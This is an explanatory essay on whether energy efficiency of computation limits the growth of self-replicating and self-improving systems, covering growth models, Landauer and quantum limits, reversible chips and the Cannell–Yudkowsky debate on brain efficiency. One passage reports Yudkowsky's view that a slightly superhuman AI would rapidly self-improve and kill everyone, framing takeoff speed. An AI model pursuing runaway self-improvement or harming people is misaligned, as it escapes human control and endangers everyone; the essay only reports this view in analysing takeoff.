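# Does computational efficiency limit the long-run expansion of replicating or self-improving systems?

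## What would it mean for efficiency to limit expansion?

A replicator is a machine, organism or industrial system that can build a copy of itself from raw materials and energy. Each copy can build further copies, so a population of replicators grows faster as it gets larger, until something stops it. A self-improving system has a similar feedback loop, in which its output raises its later ability to improve itself.

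Writers disagree about how much computational efficiency, meaning the useful computation obtained per joule of energy, affects the long-run outcome of growth in replicating or self-improving systems. Some think energy is so plentiful that efficiency hardly matters. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), an essay on engineering intergalactic settlement, estimates, for example, that launching trillions of probes would take about 0.1% of the Sun's energy over a few thousand years. Others, including Jacob Cannell, think efficiency matters a great deal. His essay *Brain Efficiency* compares brains and computer chips with the physical limits on both.

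The idea of a self-reproducing machine goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who described one in lectures in 1948 and 1949. His machine sits in a store of loose parts, of as few as eight kinds, and carries a memory tape. Following the instructions on the tape, it uses a manipulator arm to assemble a second machine from the parts, then copies the tape into it. Because the machine both follows and copies the tape, any change in the tape passes to all the descendants. Von Neumann took the supply of parts for granted, but later designers had to find parts and energy in rock and sunlight. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilisation could reach other galaxies, uses the term "von Neumann probe" for a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds where it lands. It points out that an acorn is close to a natural version of this,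 a solar-powered machine weighing about a gram that builds a very large factory for making acorns.

### Rate, ceiling and total

"Efficiency limits expansion" can mean that an inefficient system grows more slowly, that it stops growing at a smaller size, or that it does less computing over its whole existence. People who argue about the question often switch between these meanings, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

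Cannell's argument is mostly about the rate. Suppose the human brain falls short of the practical physical limits on energy efficiency by a factor of a million. Then computers that have just caught up with the brain still have a millionfold improvement ahead of them, and machines that design better machines might get through it quickly. If the brain already sits near the limits, AI will have used up most of the slack merely by drawing level, and what follows will be slower. (How near the limits are is a question for the physics of computing.)

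A comment on the post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* estimates how many artificial general intelligences (AIs with roughly human abilities across the board) the world's power supply could run. It puts world power production at under 5 terawatts (TW, a trillion watts) and supposes that each AI draws 20 kilowatts, which gives a ceiling of 250 million. Cannell puts the brain's own consumption at about 10 watts, and the same supply could run 500 billion machines that drew that little. Neither figure indicates how soon anyone would get there. The comment describes the manufacture of graphics chips as by far the tighter bottleneck at the time, which makes chips the binding constraint, meaning the one limit that holds growth back at a given stage, so that relaxing any other changes little.

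*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic, 2017) considers the total amount of computation a civilisation can perform. The minimum energy needed for a computation is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling, so a joule saved for the far future could power up to 10^30 times as much computation as a joule used now. On this reasoning, a civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible would gather its energy and wait. In a 2013 paper on whether a civilisation could launch probes at every galaxy within reach, two of the three authors wrote that imperfectly efficient solar collectors were no problem with the Sun's whole output available. The two claims are compatible, because a civilisation can have ample energy for a project while efficiency still determines how much computation it can perform in the end.

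### A one-line model of growth

The rate is the easiest of the three to put into numbers. Take a system that collects energy, spends some of it on computing, and puts all the rest into building more of itself:

growth rate = (power captured per kg − power spent on computing per kg) ÷ energy needed to build a kg

Watts are joules per second, so the division gives a fraction per second, the rate at which the system adds to its own mass. A reasonable round figure for the energy needed to build a kilogram is 100 megajoules (MJ). *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas 2000), which analyses how fast runaway nanorobots could consume the biosphere, uses about that much for the designs Freitas could foresee. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle 2004), a survey of replicator designs, calculates 48 MJ for a kilogram of the bacterium *E. coli*. The figure for power captured, 10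 watts per kilogram, is more of a guess, but a square metre of collector that weighed 10 kg and delivered 100 watts would meet it.

With no computing, 10 watts takes 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, to supply 100 MJ. This is the energy payback time, the time an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it. The doubling time is 0.69 times as long, about 80 days, because in the model every new gram starts working at once. If the builders wait until a whole copy is finished before switching it on, which Freitas considers more practical, doubling takes the full 116 days. For comparison, Freitas and Merkle describe a 1995 proposal by Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt for solar-powered desert robots that would double in number every three to six months.

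Now suppose that computing takes a share of the power, and that the computers then become a hundred times more efficient while doing the same work.

| Share of power that computing takes at first | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Growth speeds up by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89 days | 80 days | 1.11 |
| 50% | 160 days | 81 days | 2.0 |
| 90% | 802 days | 81 days | 9.9 |
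| 99% | 22 years | 81 days | 99 |

A hundredfold efficiency gain speeds growth by 11% in the top row and nearly tenfold in the third. Even if computing used no energy, the doubling time could not fall below 80 days, because collecting and building would take as long as before. Whether efficiency limits the growth rate therefore largely depends on the share of its energy that a growing system uses for computing. The other inputs can easily matter more. Freitas and Merkle give about 0.1 MJ per kilogram for nearly reversible manufacturing and around 10,000 MJ for one early design of molecular assembler, a microscopic machine that would build things molecule by molecule. At 10 watts per kilogram, the payback time would be under three hours for the first and about 32 years for the second.

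In the same model, computational efficiency can affect the system's maximum size much more than its growth rate. Suppose the system already captures all the available energy, so that each added kilogram needs power for computing but brings in no more. Growth then stops when computing uses the entire supply. If nothing else uses power, a hundredfold cut in the computing power needed per kilogram lets the system reach a hundred times the mass, even in the top row of the table, where the same cut hardly changes the growth rate. Real machines also need power for repair, which would make the gain smaller.

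The discussion so far has treated computing as an overhead, but it may instead be the system's product. Suppose two systems collect energy and build at the same speed, but one gets a thousandth as much computation from each watt. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so while both are growing, the less efficient system reaches any given output about ten doublings after the other. At 80 days per doubling, that is a delay of a little over two years. This is negligible over centuries, so efficiency matters little to someone who cares only about when a certain capability arrives. But once both systems are using all the available energy, the less efficient one produces a thousandth of the other's output, and waiting does not close the gap.

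### How much energy there is to grow into

The energy supply can also be measured in doublings. The world's total energy use is about 20 TW (the 5 TW in the comment on Cannell's figures matches electricity alone). Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 170,000 TW, which is 13 doublings more. The Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10^26 watts, is about 44 doublings above present use. Capturing most of it would take a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors orbiting the star, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who published the idea in 1960. Discover's *Our Next Billion Years* puts the available energy at a trillion times what humanity uses today, or about 40 doublings. That estimate is too low by a factor of nearly 20, but the error moves the limit by only four doublings. A modest inefficiency would likewise make little difference to the number of doublings available.

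How long 44 doublings take depends on the growth rate. Energy use that grew by 2% a year would double every 35 years, match all the sunlight falling on Earth after about 450 years and match the Sun's output after about 1,500. At the model's doubling time of 80 days, the same growth would take less than ten years. This is not a forecast, because other constraints, including the supply of matter, would limit growth long before the end. At 10 watts per kilogram, machinery using the Sun's whole output would weigh more than a hundred times as much as Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg can build their swarm from half of Mercury only because they spread the metal into mirrors of about 4 kg per square metre, close to the Sun, where each kilogram catches far more light.

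According to Freitas and Merkle, a population can keep growing exponentially only if it has plentiful material, energy and information, and somewhere to put its waste, including heat. It also needs room to spread, so that older machines do not block newer ones, and its members must not break down or meet a predator too soon. If any of these conditions fails, growth becomes slower than exponential or stops.

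The usual description of a population running into a fixed ceiling is the logistic equation:

growth per unit of time = R × N × (1 − N/K)

N is the number of replicators, R is their unconstrained growth rate, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest number the environment can support. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When N reaches half of K, each replicator multiplies at half the full rate, and as N approaches K, growth falls toward zero, so N traces an S-shaped curve over time. The dispute about rate concerns R, and the dispute about the ceiling concerns K. Freitas and Merkle note that organisms show a matching shift in strategy, from breeding fast while there is space to using resources well once the environment is full.

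The curve also shows that a large surplus is little reassurance. A population that uses a thousandth of its supply is only about ten doublings from the limit. An argument that supply is abundant can therefore be correct now and stop being correct on a date that anyone who knows the growth rate could calculate in advance.

A lasting plateau needs a supply that renews itself. Sunlight is a flow, arriving at a rate its user can't speed up, whereas a coal seam is a stock, a fixed quantity that can be burned quickly or slowly, but only once. By Freitas's figures, the living matter on a square metre of land holds about 100 MJ of recoverable chemical energy, while direct sunlight supplies at most about 10 MJ over an eight-hour day. A replicator that ate the vegetation could grow very fast on the equivalent of ten days' sunlight, but would then have to live on sunlight as it arrived.

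A galaxy also supplies energy both as a flow of starlight and as a stock of mass. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* estimates that over their lifetimes, stars release only a few per cent of the energy that an advanced civilisation could extract from the galaxy's mass, chiefly by feeding matter to black holes. The total computing a system does depends on which kind of supply it uses. With a flow, the total is power times efficiency times duration, and uncaptured light is lost, so each year of delay reduces the total. With a stock, the total is the stock times the efficiency at the time of use, so a system that doubles its efficiency before using the stock gets twice as much computing from it. The advice to wait for a colder universe therefore makes sense only for energy that can be stored.

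## How much more efficient can computers become?

Ordinary chips can probably become around a hundred times more efficient before they reach physical limits. Larger gains would require computers that avoid erasing information, and those save energy only by running slowly.

### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that a computer releases when it erases a bit. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett 2003) explains the reasoning. The basic laws of motion never merge two different physical states into one. Erasing a bit seems to do that, because a memory cell that held either a 0 or a 1 ends up holding a 0. The difference between the two starting states must therefore survive somewhere else, usually as heat, in the random motion of atoms in the chip and its surroundings.

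The amount of heat follows from the simplest possible memory, a box with a single gas molecule in it. A partition divides the box, and the molecule represents 0 when it is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. To erase the bit, first remove the partition, so that the molecule can wander through the whole box. Then push a piston in from the right until the molecule has only the left half to move in. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing it takes work, and halving the volume at a constant temperature takes

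work = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. The molecule has the same energy at the end as at the start, so all the work leaves the box as heat. This heat is 2.9 zeptojoules (zJ, 10^-21 joules) at 300 K, about room temperature. At 3 K, close to the present temperature of deep space, it is a hundredth of that, 0.029 zJ.

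Refrigerating a computer on Earth doesn't get around the limit. Even an ideal refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 K to 300 K, so the minimum total energy is the same as for a computer running at room temperature. A colder computer saves energy only if its surroundings are cold too, which is why the temperature of the universe matters in the far future.

Experiments have come close to the limit. Physicists first measured the heat from erasing a single bit in 2012, and in 2016 another group flipped a magnetic bit at 300 K using about 4.2 zJ, 44% above the minimum. Some philosophers of physics still object to Landauer's principle. John Earman and John Norton argue that it adds nothing to the second law of thermodynamics. Bennett grants that it is in a sense a restatement of that law, but considers it useful.

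### Why real chips use so much more

A memory that used only kT ln 2 of energy per bit would be useless in practice. A chip holds a bit in place with an energy barrier, but the random motion of atoms sometimes knocks the bit over it. Each jolt has a chance of roughly e^(−E/kT) of doing this, where E is the height of the barrier, so a barrier of kT ln 2 would fail at about half of the jolts.

Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI, has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second. If each transistor has one chance to fail at each tick, there are about 1.5 × 10^20 chances a second. Barriers of 40 kT would let through some 600 errors a second, and barriers of 60 kT about one error in nine days. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, allow between 10 and 100 kT for reliable storage. (They give the Landauer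 limit at 300 K as 4 zJ, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but the slip is too small to affect their estimate.)

The formula kT ln 2 applies to an erasure that takes unlimited time. A faster erasure needs extra work, in inverse proportion to the time it takes. Chips also use energy to move bits along wires, and in conventional designs nearly all the energy that charges a wire turns to heat. The table uses typical energy values that Ho and colleagues collected, in femtojoules (fJ, 10^-15 joules).

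| Operation | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1 to 100 fJ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers | 150 fJ | 50 million |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 600 fJ | 200 million |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5,000 fJ | 1.7 billion |

The second row somewhat overstates the waste, because an arithmetic operation erases many bits. The other rows are fairer comparisons, and they fit the estimate in *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley 2020) that conventional computers typically use around 10^8 times the minimum energy. Sending a single bit across the chip takes four times as much energy as an arithmetic operation.

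### The room left in conventional chips

A factor of 10^8 might suggest that ordinary chips have a very long way to go. Ho and colleagues conclude that most of it is out of reach for the present technology, CMOS, in which transistors switch electric charge on and off. Their model adds up two costs:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

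The estimate uses a plausible range for each quantity at its best achievable value. An operation on 4-bit numbers, the least precise kind that AI training might use, would need between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches. The low figure comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at any one time. The high figure allows for the extra circuitry that real chips need to control their arithmetic. The H100, for example, has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock tick. Even if only a third of them serve those operations, that is ten times as many as a bare multiplier would need.

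Wires are harder to improve than transistors. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, but a wire's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. Lowering the voltage helps a lot, because the energy depends on the square of the voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. Transistors can in theory switch at 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues doubt that complex circuits could work at that voltage and take 0.1 volts as the lowest realistic value.

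Drawing values at random from all these ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. That is about 207 times as efficient as the H100, after adjusting for the H100's 16-bit numbers. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, so the remaining gain is between roughly 40-fold and 1,000-fold. Even at the central estimate, one 4-bit operation would still use about 74,000 times the energy needed to erase one bit.

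The efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement on the H100, which went on sale in 2022, would take about 21 years, so conventional chips would reach their ceiling in the early 2040s. If the trend has held, the chips of 2026 are nearly three times as efficient as the H100, and a factor of about 75 remains. Comparing this extrapolation with measured figures for new chips requires care. A manufacturer that moves from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers can report many more operations per joule (about 16 times as many, on the assumption Ho and colleagues use), but the estimate of 207 excludes that gain.

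The hundredfold improvement in the table of doubling times is therefore about the most that conventional chips can still gain. Ho and colleagues exclude optical connections, analog circuits, computing inside the memory, carbon nanotubes and reversible logic, so a change of technology could allow larger gains.

### Computing without erasing

Most computers erase information constantly, even when no one deletes anything. An AND gate, for instance, takes two inputs and outputs 1 only if both are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, so they can't be recovered from the output alone.

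A Toffoli gate can compute AND without losing information. It has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two inputs through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input starts at 0, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs. Running the gate a second time restores all three original inputs.

A computer made of these gates accumulates intermediate results it cannot erase. Landauer thought this ruled out useful computing because the memory would fill up. In 1973 Bennett showed that the computer can run its program forward, copy the answer into blank memory, and then run the program backward, which returns all the intermediate results to zero. Only the input and the answer remain. According to Bennett, this need not take much more time or memory than the original program.

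The method works because a computer's intermediate results are not random. Erasing a random bit unavoidably releases heat, because it moves disorder out of the memory into the surroundings. Erasing a bit that the computer could have worked out from its other data releases the same heat unnecessarily.

Reversible logic doesn't save energy by itself, however. As *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* points out, a computer can be logically reversible and still give off heat, so the hardware has to operate gently as well. Suppose that a circuit must charge a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V. If it connects the wire straight to a supply at that voltage, resistance turns ½CV² into heat, however small the resistance is. If it raises the supply voltage gradually over a time t, the heat is only about

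CV² × RC/t

where R is the resistance and t is much longer than RC. Taking ten times as long cuts the heat by a factor of ten. The circuit can then lower the voltage just as gradually and recover most of the stored energy for the next operation.

In a reversible computer, the heat per operation is proportional to speed, so power use is proportional to the square of speed. Hannah Earley, who wrote *Engines of Parsimony* and later co-founded the reversible-chip company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy by a factor of four. That figure applies to the energy used per second, or power. The energy per operation falls by half, because the chip also does half as many operations each second. Two chips at half speed therefore do as much work as one at full speed and use half the power.

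In electronics, the saving from running more slowly eventually runs out because transistors leak. Based on figures in Ho and colleagues, a modern transistor leaks about 1.3 × 10^-13 watts. At one millisecond per operation, the leak alone would use 0.13 fJ, slightly more than the best present gates use to switch. Molecules may do better. Bennett notes that cells copy DNA into RNA through chemical reactions that are reversible in practice as well as in principle.

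### Why large reversible computers do better

A computer's heat can leave only through its surface. Michael Frank, a pioneer of reversible computing, first described the advantage this gives large reversible machines. Earley later proved that no computer, classical or quantum, can scale better.

Suppose each square metre of a computer's surface can shed at most φ watts of heat. In a conventional computer, each operation releases a fixed amount of heat e, so a machine with surface area A can perform at most φA/e operations per second. Adding processors to the interior does not raise this limit, because their extra heat could not escape.

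In a reversible computer the heat per operation falls with speed, so the designer can fill the whole volume V with devices and run them all more slowly. Let there be n devices per cubic metre, each performing f operations per second and releasing heat bf per operation. The total heat is nV × bf². Setting this equal to φA gives

f = √(φA ÷ nbV)

total operations per second = nVf = √(nφ/b) × √(AV)

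A sphere's area grows as the square of its radius and its volume as the cube, so the conventional computer's output grows as R² and the reversible computer's as R^2.5. Making both machines a hundred times wider multiplies the reversible one's advantage by ten. The second part of *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) adds that this advantage appears only above a threshold size, below which the two kinds perform equally. When the machines are so massive that they approach gravitational collapse, the output of both kinds grows more slowly with size, and Earley finds that they perform equally again at about the size of the visible universe.

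The reversible machine needs more hardware, and building it takes energy too. A computer that runs at a tenth of the speed needs ten times as many devices for the same output. Let s be the slowdown, B the energy needed to build the hardware for full speed, p the power it uses at full speed and T the time for which it will run. Then

total energy = B × s + pT ÷ s

The total energy is smallest when s = √(pT/B), because building and running the hardware then use equal amounts of energy. We assume, as before, that building a kilogram of hardware takes 100 MJ. We also assume that the hardware draws 100 watts per kilogram at full speed.

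| Time in use | Best slowdown | Total energy falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 80 days | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 18 | 9 |
| 1,000 years | 180 | 90 |

Reversible computing does more to increase the total amount of computation than to speed up growth, because it saves energy by running slowly and so needs more hardware. A population of machines that doubles every 80 days gains little from it, since the energy used to build the extra hardware could have gone into growth, while a civilisation that has stopped growing and expects to last for millennia gains a great deal.

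### Test chips that recover energy

Frank worked on test systems with reversible logic at MIT in the 1990s. The most advanced recent results come from Vaire, a London company. In May 2025, Fortune reported that Vaire's components could halve the electricity many computations need, based on the company's initial tests (Kahn 2025). No one had yet independently verified the claim.

Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, moves energy back and forth between its logic and a resonator, a circuit that oscillates like a pendulum. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* stresses that the power supply that does this is on the chip itself. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, a circuit that adds numbers, with data moving at 500 MHz. A factor of 1.0 would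 mean no net gain. TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer* reports that the chip cuts power by around 30%. This matches the adder's figure if the factor is the energy used without recovery divided by the energy used with it. By that definition, the capacitor array would save 44%, close to the half that Vaire claimed.

These gains are small so far, since conventional chips usually become 1.41 times as efficient in about 16 months. An adder is also only a small part of a processor, and moving data often uses more energy than arithmetic. Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had concentrated on the resonator and left the logic simple and unoptimised, and that a second chip would aim to be competitive in power, performance and area. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* also describes the company's early chips as a proof of concept. They show that a circuit running at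 a practical speed can recover more energy than the recovery equipment uses. It is still unknown how much of the possible saving a full processor could achieve.

### The limits from quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics limits how fast any machine can compute, however little heat it gives off. For each operation, a computer has to change into a physical state that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the previous one. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, prove that a system with average energy E (above its lowest possible energy) needs at least a time h/4E for such a change, where h is Planck's constant. Over a long sequence of changes, its maximum rate is 2E/h, or about 3 × 10^33 operations per second for each joule. An older limit used the spread of the system's energy instead of the average. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on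 the rate of quantum dynamics*, explain that the two limits coincide when the spread and average are equal, and that some states reach them exactly.

The largest figures come from counting all of a computer's mass as energy, using E = mc². Hans Bremermann did a calculation of this kind in 1962, and Earley gives the resulting limit as 1.36 × 10^50 operations per second per kilogram. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second for a one-kilogram computer. Lloyd's figure is exactly four times Bremermann's because Bremermann's formula allows E/h changes per second, while Lloyd uses 4E/h, the rate a system can reach when it flips between two states.

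Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would store about 10^31 bits in one litre. To do so, it would have to convert all its matter into radiation at more than 500 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. In a real laptop, nearly all the energy remains in the mass of its particles, and storing each bit takes billions of electrons. For ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd estimates about 10^40 operations per second per kilogram.

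The quantum limits are much looser than the heat limits because they depend on the energy a machine contains, while the Landauer limit depends on the energy it turns into heat. A joule that stays in the machine can support up to 3 × 10^33 operations per second for as long as the machine runs. A joule used to erase bits at room temperature can erase up to 3.5 × 10^20 of them before it has all become heat. If Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter erased one bit in each of its 10^40 operations per second, it would give off about 3 × 10^19 watts, or 170 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Any computer that erases bits will produce heat faster than it can be removed long before the computer reaches the quantum limit.

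### What reversible computers still pay for errors

Correcting errors releases heat even in a reversible computer, because the machine must record which bits were wrong and eventually erase that record. Lloyd calculates that each erroneous bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings. His one-litre "ultimate laptop" would overheat if it made more than one error in 10^10 operations. Even at that rate, about 4 × 10^26 watts would have to flow through it, slightly more than the Sun's total output.

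Levitin and Toffoli, in *Thermodynamic cost of reversible computing*, add that this cost especially affects reversible machines. They must preserve all their information from beginning to end, so they must correct every error that noise introduces. A conventional computer regularly discards data, and some errors disappear with it.

Making spare copies at the start cannot replace continual error correction for long. *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* proves that a noisy reversible circuit that receives all its inputs at the start must grow exponentially with the number of successive steps. *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (2021) describes a scheme that takes a majority vote among three copies after each step, so each additional step triples the number of copies needed at the start. Twenty steps would take 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, copies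 of each input. The same paper shows that a grid of simple reversible cells that all update at once and are subject to noise loses an input of size n within about log n steps. A long computation therefore needs a steady supply of blank bits, and erasing used bits releases heat. *Reversible Fault-Tolerant Logic* gives designs that work despite noise, but their overhead becomes considerable as the error rate nears the maximum they can tolerate.

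If errors are rare, correcting them takes very little energy. A machine that made one error in every trillion operations would need at least a trillionth of the Landauer limit per operation. Noise that occurs at a steady rate whether or not a device is working, such as cosmic rays, is harder to handle. Slowing the machine down doesn't reduce these errors, and the heat from correcting them grows with the machine's volume, while cooling grows only with its surface area.

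Suppose devices sit 10 nanometres apart, each makes one error every twelve days, and the surface can shed 10 kilowatts of heat per square metre. Correcting errors would then use all the cooling capacity of a sphere at 300 K with a radius of about 10,000 km, somewhat larger than the Earth. A larger machine could fill only an outer layer with devices, and its output would again grow in proportion to its surface area, like a conventional computer's. With noisier devices, the advantage of reversible computing would stop growing at a smaller size.

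## Does efficiency matter for AI when electricity is cheap?

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so at present a more efficient chip makes an AI only slightly cheaper to run. Efficiency has a much larger effect on how many AIs a given power supply can support. Jacob Cannell and his critics disagree largely about which of these effects matters more.

### How Cannell estimates the brain's efficiency

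Cannell is arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects an AI slightly smarter than people to improve itself very quickly and then kill everyone. Yudkowsky bases this partly on the claim that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, which Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell puts the gap at about a factor of ten for a conventional computer of the brain's size, and therefore expects a slower takeoff (the climb from human ability to far beyond it).

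Cannell's estimate starts with wiring, which fills most of the brain. He treats a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long and assumes that each segment uses 1 electronvolt (eV, 1.6 × 10^-19 joules) to pass on a bit reliably, about 39 times kT at room temperature. His figures imply roughly a million kilometres of nerve fibre carrying about 10 bits a second, which would use about 1 watt. Less reliable signals would reduce this to 0.1 watts.

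The same model predicts that a chip running at 1 volt needs about 100 femtojoules (fJ) to send a bit one millimetre. This is close to what real chips use, but it supports the model less than it seems to, because the match doesn't hold at low voltages. A typical chip wire needs about 100 fJ per millimetre at 0.7 volts, in line with Cannell's model. The energy falls with the square of the voltage, so at 0.1 volts the wire needs only 2 fJ, while the model predicts 10. Random noise wouldn't prevent a wire from working at 2 fJ, which is still hundreds of thousands of times kT. The one-nanometre segments therefore don't set a firm minimum on the energy needed, even for ordinary metal wires.

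The other part of the estimate concerns synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another. Cannell counts each signal that crosses a synapse as one multiplication of the incoming signal by the strength of the connection. The brain has 2 × 10^14 synapses, each active about once every two seconds, so it performs about 10^14 multiplications a second. He allows that the number could be up to ten times higher.

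A synapse represents a quantity by the number of ions that cross a membrane. That number fluctuates randomly by about its square root, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many ions. Eight bits takes 4^8, or about 65,000 ions. At 0.1 eV per ion, one multiplication uses about 10^-15 joules, and all the brain's synapses together use between 0.1 and 1 watt.

Wiring and synapses together then need at least 0.2 to 2 watts, compared with the roughly 10 watts the brain uses. This minimum depends heavily on the assumed synaptic precision of eight bits. Measurements that Cannell cites put the average nearer five bits, which would take only about 1,000 ions and cut the minimum for synapses 64-fold. He keeps the higher figure partly because the most precise synapses use most of the energy, and partly because artificial neural networks seem to need five to eight bits to learn.

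### The dispute over the physics

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) disputes most of these steps. It argues that moving a bit does not erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for wiring. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it could recover the energy that set it moving. Reliable storage also doesn't have to use more than kT ln 2 per erasure, because a machine can in principle recover most of the energy that held the bit in place. And physics doesn't require multiplication to be done by counting ions. A digital machine that multiplied two 8-bit numbers and then discarded them would have to erase only 16 bits, which requires at most 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV in Cannell's estimate.

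Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which turn all of a bit's energy into heat whenever they switch. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier has over a thousand transistors and erases intermediate results at every stage, so reaching 0.32 eV would require reversible logic. Another commenter objected that "thermodynamic limits" was a misleading term for the limits of conventional machines, and Cannell agreed that he should add the qualifier.

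Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who offered the *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, was unconvinced by DaemonicSigil because the original essay had clearly excluded exotic hardware. He reports in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that the contest drew over a hundred technical comments.

One of those comments asked how a synapse could be anywhere near a limit when every signal involves pumping thousands of ions and molecules back to where they started. Cannell answers that the large number of ions makes the signal precise. This answer works for synapses if they need that precision, but it doesn't cover everything cells do. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, Riedel mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits, and thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere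 near the Landauer limit.

For chips that anyone can build soon, the evidence favours Cannell over Yudkowsky. Cannell estimates that a 2021 graphics chip did about as much arithmetic per second as the brain but used 30 times the power. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that conventional chips could become 207 times as efficient as the H100, a slightly later model. If both estimates are right, the best conventional chips will be roughly ten times as efficient as the brain, a useful gain but far below Yudkowsky's figure of half a million. His figure is reasonable only for machines that nobody yet knows how to make.

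Another problem is that no one knows how much of the brain's activity counts as useful computation. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) tries several ways of counting and gets very different answers. The table compares two of them with the estimates above.

| What the brain has to do | Least power needed | Brain's actual power, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate the electrical behaviour of every synapse in detail, erasing one bit per arithmetic operation | 2.9 watts | 7 |
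| Send signals along conventional wires and multiply with ions to 8-bit precision | 0.2 to 2 watts | 5 to 50 |
| Multiply digitally to 8-bit precision, with reversible logic and free wiring | 5 to 50 microwatts | 200,000 to 2 million |
| Make one yes-or-no decision for each nerve impulse | 0.0003 microwatts | 70 billion |

(The first and last rows take the brain's power as 20 watts, as Sandberg does, and the others as 10. Sandberg puts the Landauer limit at body temperature at 1.3 zeptojoules, but the formula gives 3.0, so the table uses that.)

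The brain's estimated efficiency ranges from nearly perfect to almost zero, depending on which row of the table is used. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats Landauer-scale limits as conceptual reference points far beyond current hardware. For practical purposes, it recommends comparing machines' energy efficiency on a fixed task under stated conditions.

### Why the brain is a poor guide to an AI's power use

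Several writers have compared computers with the brain and concluded that human-level AI would need an impossible amount of power. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts, a trillion times what the brain uses. He thought computers would need about 120 years of steady improvement to match the brain's efficiency.

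Sandberg wrote his report in reply. The graphics chips of the time could have performed about 10^22 operations a second on 10 terawatts. Most published estimates for the brain are far lower, and a collection of estimates that he cites has a median of 10^18. Multiplying an assumed number of operations by the energy each one uses can give "any answer you want", as he puts it.

His deeper objection is that an AI need not do what the brain does. Sorting a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer a tiny fraction of a second, because people do such tasks with slow, redundant mental processes. Even a simulation of the brain can omit much of the biological detail. One detailed model of a nerve cell takes 1,200 operations for each millisecond simulated, while a simpler model that reproduces much of the same behaviour takes 13. We know from the brain that human-level thought is possible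 on 20 watts, but we can't infer from it how much energy another design would need.

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, revived the argument with better data. They started from a Swiss project that simulates brain tissue in fine biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours, or about 7.8 billion joules. A human brain has some 10,000 times as many neurons, so running one in real time at that efficiency would take about 78 terawatts, nearly four times humanity's total energy use. They then assumed that a superintelligence must outdo the whole human population:

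power = power of one brain × inefficiency of computers × number of brains × margin of superiority

Multiplying 12 watts per brain by an inefficiency of 2.7 × 10^13, 8 billion brains and a margin of three gives 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. The paper's own simulation figures imply an inefficiency about a quarter as large, but correcting this hardly changes the conclusion. The choice of benchmark matters far more, since Cannell estimates that an AI with a brain-sized neural network would need about 1 kilowatt, 78 billion times less than the simulation would need.

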